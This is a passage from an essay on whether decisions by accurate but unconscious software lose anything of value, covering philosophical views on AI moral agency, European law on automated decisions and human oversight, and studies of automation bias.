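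We also don't usually want someone making a decision to have a personal stake in it. A judge who stands to gain from a ruling has to withdraw from the case, and a surgeon paid for each operation has a reason to recommend too many. We do want them to care about getting it right and about the person in front of them. Caring often makes their decisions more accurate, since a surgeon who cares will read the scan again when something looks odd. But a gain in accuracy can't support an objection to software that is already as accurate.

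Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a task needed judgement, but he gave no clear rule for telling which tasks those are. He also set a standard for judgement that people often fail to meet. Elliott Hauser, reviewing *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that racism and sexism existed in people long before they appeared in algorithms, and wishes Smith had discussed people who lack judgement. Anyone choosing between a judge and a formula has to compare the formula with the judges a court actually has.

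The idea of a stake does support a different conclusion, that the woman should decide, because she has the most to gain or lose from the operation. If the software or the surgeon chose for her, she would lose something even if the choice were right, because it is her back and her life. A patient's right to decide protects her from that loss, and it applies equally against a conscious surgeon and an unconscious program.

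### When nobody can answer for a decision

If the operation goes badly, the woman will want to know why the surgeon recommended it and whether anyone was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility can concern who should take the blame for what happened, or what someone has a duty to do in the future.

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) thought computers were already destroying both. He had in mind the systems that American forces used to select targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had patched these together over many years, and most had left by the time anyone used them. Nobody understood a whole system or dared to change it much in case it stopped working. Officials went on believing that they were making policy, but no human was responsible for "what the machine says".

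Weizenbaum's father used to end arguments by telling him "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the author's values and disagree with them. He contrasted the military targeting systems with Mathlab, a program for doing mathematics. Someone who thinks Mathlab has given a wrong answer can dispute the mathematical theory behind it, but the targeting systems had no such theory and, in effect, no author.

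This is a strong objection to systems that nobody understands or controls. But the people in the Pentagon were conscious, and that didn't make any of them answerable. A record of how the system chose its targets and an official with the power to overrule it would have helped. Both are possible even if the system isn't conscious.

Weizenbaum also found it odd that B. F. Skinner questioned human autonomy just when people had begun to value autonomy in machines. He thought someone who lives with and depends on such machines may start to believe that people are machines too.

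### Free will without experience

Could the software itself be responsible? Many philosophers think that responsibility requires free will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
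- Its beliefs, desires and intentions are difference-making causes of what it does.

The last condition is the test that he and Menzies applied to the neurons behind an intention. Suppose the hospital's software recommends surgery because it represents the woman's chance of recovery as 70 per cent. That representation controls the recommendation if a representation of 30 per cent would have led the software to recommend exercise, and small changes elsewhere in its circuits would have made no difference.

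List argues that whether a computer running a deterministic program can have alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. Imagine a program with two detailed states, A and B. In both, its goal is to relieve pain and it has not yet chosen how. State A always leads to surgery and state B to exercise. Someone who knows the detailed state can see only one possible outcome, but someone who describes the program only by its goals and beliefs has to allow for either. List thinks the description by goals and beliefs is the relevant one if it best explains what the system does.

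A sceptic will say that these alternatives exist only because the second description leaves something out. List can reply that our descriptions of people leave out the same things, and we still say a diner could have ordered something else. Like Chomsky, he thinks that people can make real choices even when others can predict them.

List wouldn't attribute free will to a thermostat or a simple chess program, because we can explain them just as well without treating them as agents. He would attribute it to a system so complex that no other explanation is practical. The evidence for free will then depends partly on how good our other explanations are, so better tools for understanding a system's circuits could weaken it. He could answer that even with those tools, it may still be better to explain the system by its goals, as it would be for someone who raises her hand to vote.

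List does not include experience among his conditions for free will. He says that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A zombie would have free will because it would have goals, options and control. A creature that had experiences but controlled nothing would be conscious without having free will.

This follows from how he defines the terms, and he admits that some philosophers think intentional agency itself requires consciousness. He chose "thin" definitions so that he could answer questions about free will and consciousness separately. This is a sensible approach, but it can't show that those philosophers are wrong about agency.

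List also does not claim that free will is enough for responsibility. A responsible agent must also be able to think in moral terms. Great apes probably meet his conditions for free will, but people do not hold them morally responsible for what they do.

### The reply that agency needs feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that an entity that can't feel pleasure or pain can't be a moral agent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

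- A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
- A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to her.
- Nothing matters to an entity that can't feel.
- So an entity that can't feel is not a moral agent.

If a robot sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it, Véliz says, the woman's aching arms are not a reason for the robot. It is following an instruction, has no wish to relieve her and has no idea how aching arms feel. She adds that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently.

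Her remark about persuasion fits the algorithms that screened job applicants in 2021 better than it fits current language models, which often change their answers when someone points out a consideration they missed. She can still say that the new consideration doesn't matter to the model, but her argument then depends on the premise that mattering has to be felt, which her opponents deny.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent does not need phenomenal consciousness. She thinks it does need access consciousness, because it must be able to use what it knows in reasoning. In her examples, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to believe this. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and this want needn't feel like anything either. Semler concludes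 that an unconscious robot could have beliefs, desires and intentions, and so could act intentionally. She also argues that it could have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.

Semler's examples show that particular beliefs and wants can lack any feeling, but not that a creature without any feelings at all could have them. Thea wants the marker because she wants to teach, and Véliz could say that teaching matters to Thea only because she can enjoy it or be disappointed. Semler replies that Thea's wish to share her knowledge is an abstract goal without a feeling of its own. That may be true, but Thea is conscious, so the example can't settle whether she could have this goal if she had never felt anything.

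Other philosophers avoid the problem by requiring less of a moral agent. According to *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), Luciano Floridi thinks an agent need only act towards goals and respond to ethical considerations. Semler calls views like Floridi's highly revisionary. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that we can describe an AI system as having its own morality in a functional sense, but leaves open whether full moral responsibility requires consciousness.

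Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility is for. Thomas Clark, who thinks experience plays no part in scientific explanations of behaviour, argues in *Experience and Autonomy* that we hold people responsible in order to guide their behaviour. Young children are conscious, but we excuse them because they lack the necessary foresight and self-control. He says we would have to hold a sufficiently capable robot responsible in the same way, with rewards and sanctions, whether or not it felt anything.

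If the woman only wants the hospital's software to give its true reasons, accept a correction and do better next time, the software doesn't need to feel anything. It must be able to respond to reasons, and to use and report information about its own decision, which is close to access consciousness. But she might also want whoever harmed her to feel sorry, or think that a culprit deserves to suffer. Software that feels nothing can't feel sorry or suffer. Switching it off might protect other patients, but it would not be a punishment in this sense.

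### Understanding someone else's pain

Véliz also thinks that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. Weizenbaum had similarly assumed that a therapist must share in a patient's experience of her problems and come to understand them partly through empathy.

This objection depends more directly on phenomenal consciousness than the others do. A program can know that the woman scored her pain at 8 out of 10, that it wakes her at four in the morning and that most patients with such scores want it to stop. It may still not know what any of this is like, just as Mary, in her black and white room, does not know what it is like to see colour.

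But the decision may not require knowing what pain is like. Most surgeons have never had six years of back pain. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and if one of them became a surgeon, learned from patients how much pain mattered to them and gave it the right weight, it would be odd to call her unfit to recommend an operation. A surgeon who has had back pain may even judge worse, if she assumes that other people's pain is like hers. And we are supposing that the software already makes the right recommendation, so knowing what pain is like could not improve it.

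The woman might lose someone who understands her. Many patients want a doctor who knows what they are going through, even if this doesn't change their treatment. A hospital could measure part of this by asking patients whether they felt understood, but ELIZA's users often felt understood too. If the woman later found out that nobody had been listening, she might reasonably feel deceived, even if the conversation had helped her.

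This seems the best example of a value that accuracy doesn't measure and that only a conscious being can provide. That doesn't mean a person has to make the decision, because a surgeon could sit with her, listen and understand while the software compared the treatments. A hurried surgeon who never looks up from the screen doesn't provide this value.

### What European law requires

European law gives people some protection against automated decisions, but it doesn't settle whether human judgement has a value beyond accuracy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation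 relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data, so the woman's hospital would normally need her explicit consent or a law based on a substantial public interest.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, but a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made this harder. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital might not escape Article 22 by having a surgeon sign whatever its software recommends.

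In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic. European data protection authorities likewise say in their guidelines that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had been used, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which would count as an explanation in the sense used here.

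Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, courts and medicine. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

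The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Neither article mentions consciousness. Article 14 requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system, but this means knowing about the tendency and taking it into account, which is a matter of access. Both require a human being, which would presumably exclude a conscious machine but not a zombie, since a zombie would have a human body and a competent brain. The law requires human beings because they can have authority, give reasons and face consequences, and until recently nothing else could do all three.

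### Whether overseers catch mistakes

A right to human oversight is worth little if the overseer accepts whatever the system recommends. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into categories by how suspicious they looked, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

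All of these radiologists were conscious, trained and free to disagree. Experience protected them somewhat, but even the experts missed more than half of the system's mistakes. Some of the mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway, so deference may not explain the whole fall. A 2012 review of computerised advice in medicine, by Kate Goddard and colleagues, estimated that clinicians who received wrong advice had a 26 per cent higher risk of making a wrong decision than clinicians who received none.

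People also make the opposite mistake, like the judges who overruled risk scores too often. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. They tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. So oversight seems to work best where the overseer has knowledge the system lacks, and it may become less useful as systems improve.

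Poor oversight can also put the blame in the wrong place. A nurse who has two minutes to check each recommendation, and can't see how the software reached it, has little real control over what happens. If the hospital names her as the responsible human, that gives the patient someone to blame without improving the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

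The right to contest a decision may be a better safeguard in some cases, because the person contesting it has a strong motive to find a mistake and knows facts that the system lacks. The Texas defendant who missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere could have explained this to anyone with the authority to hear a challenge.
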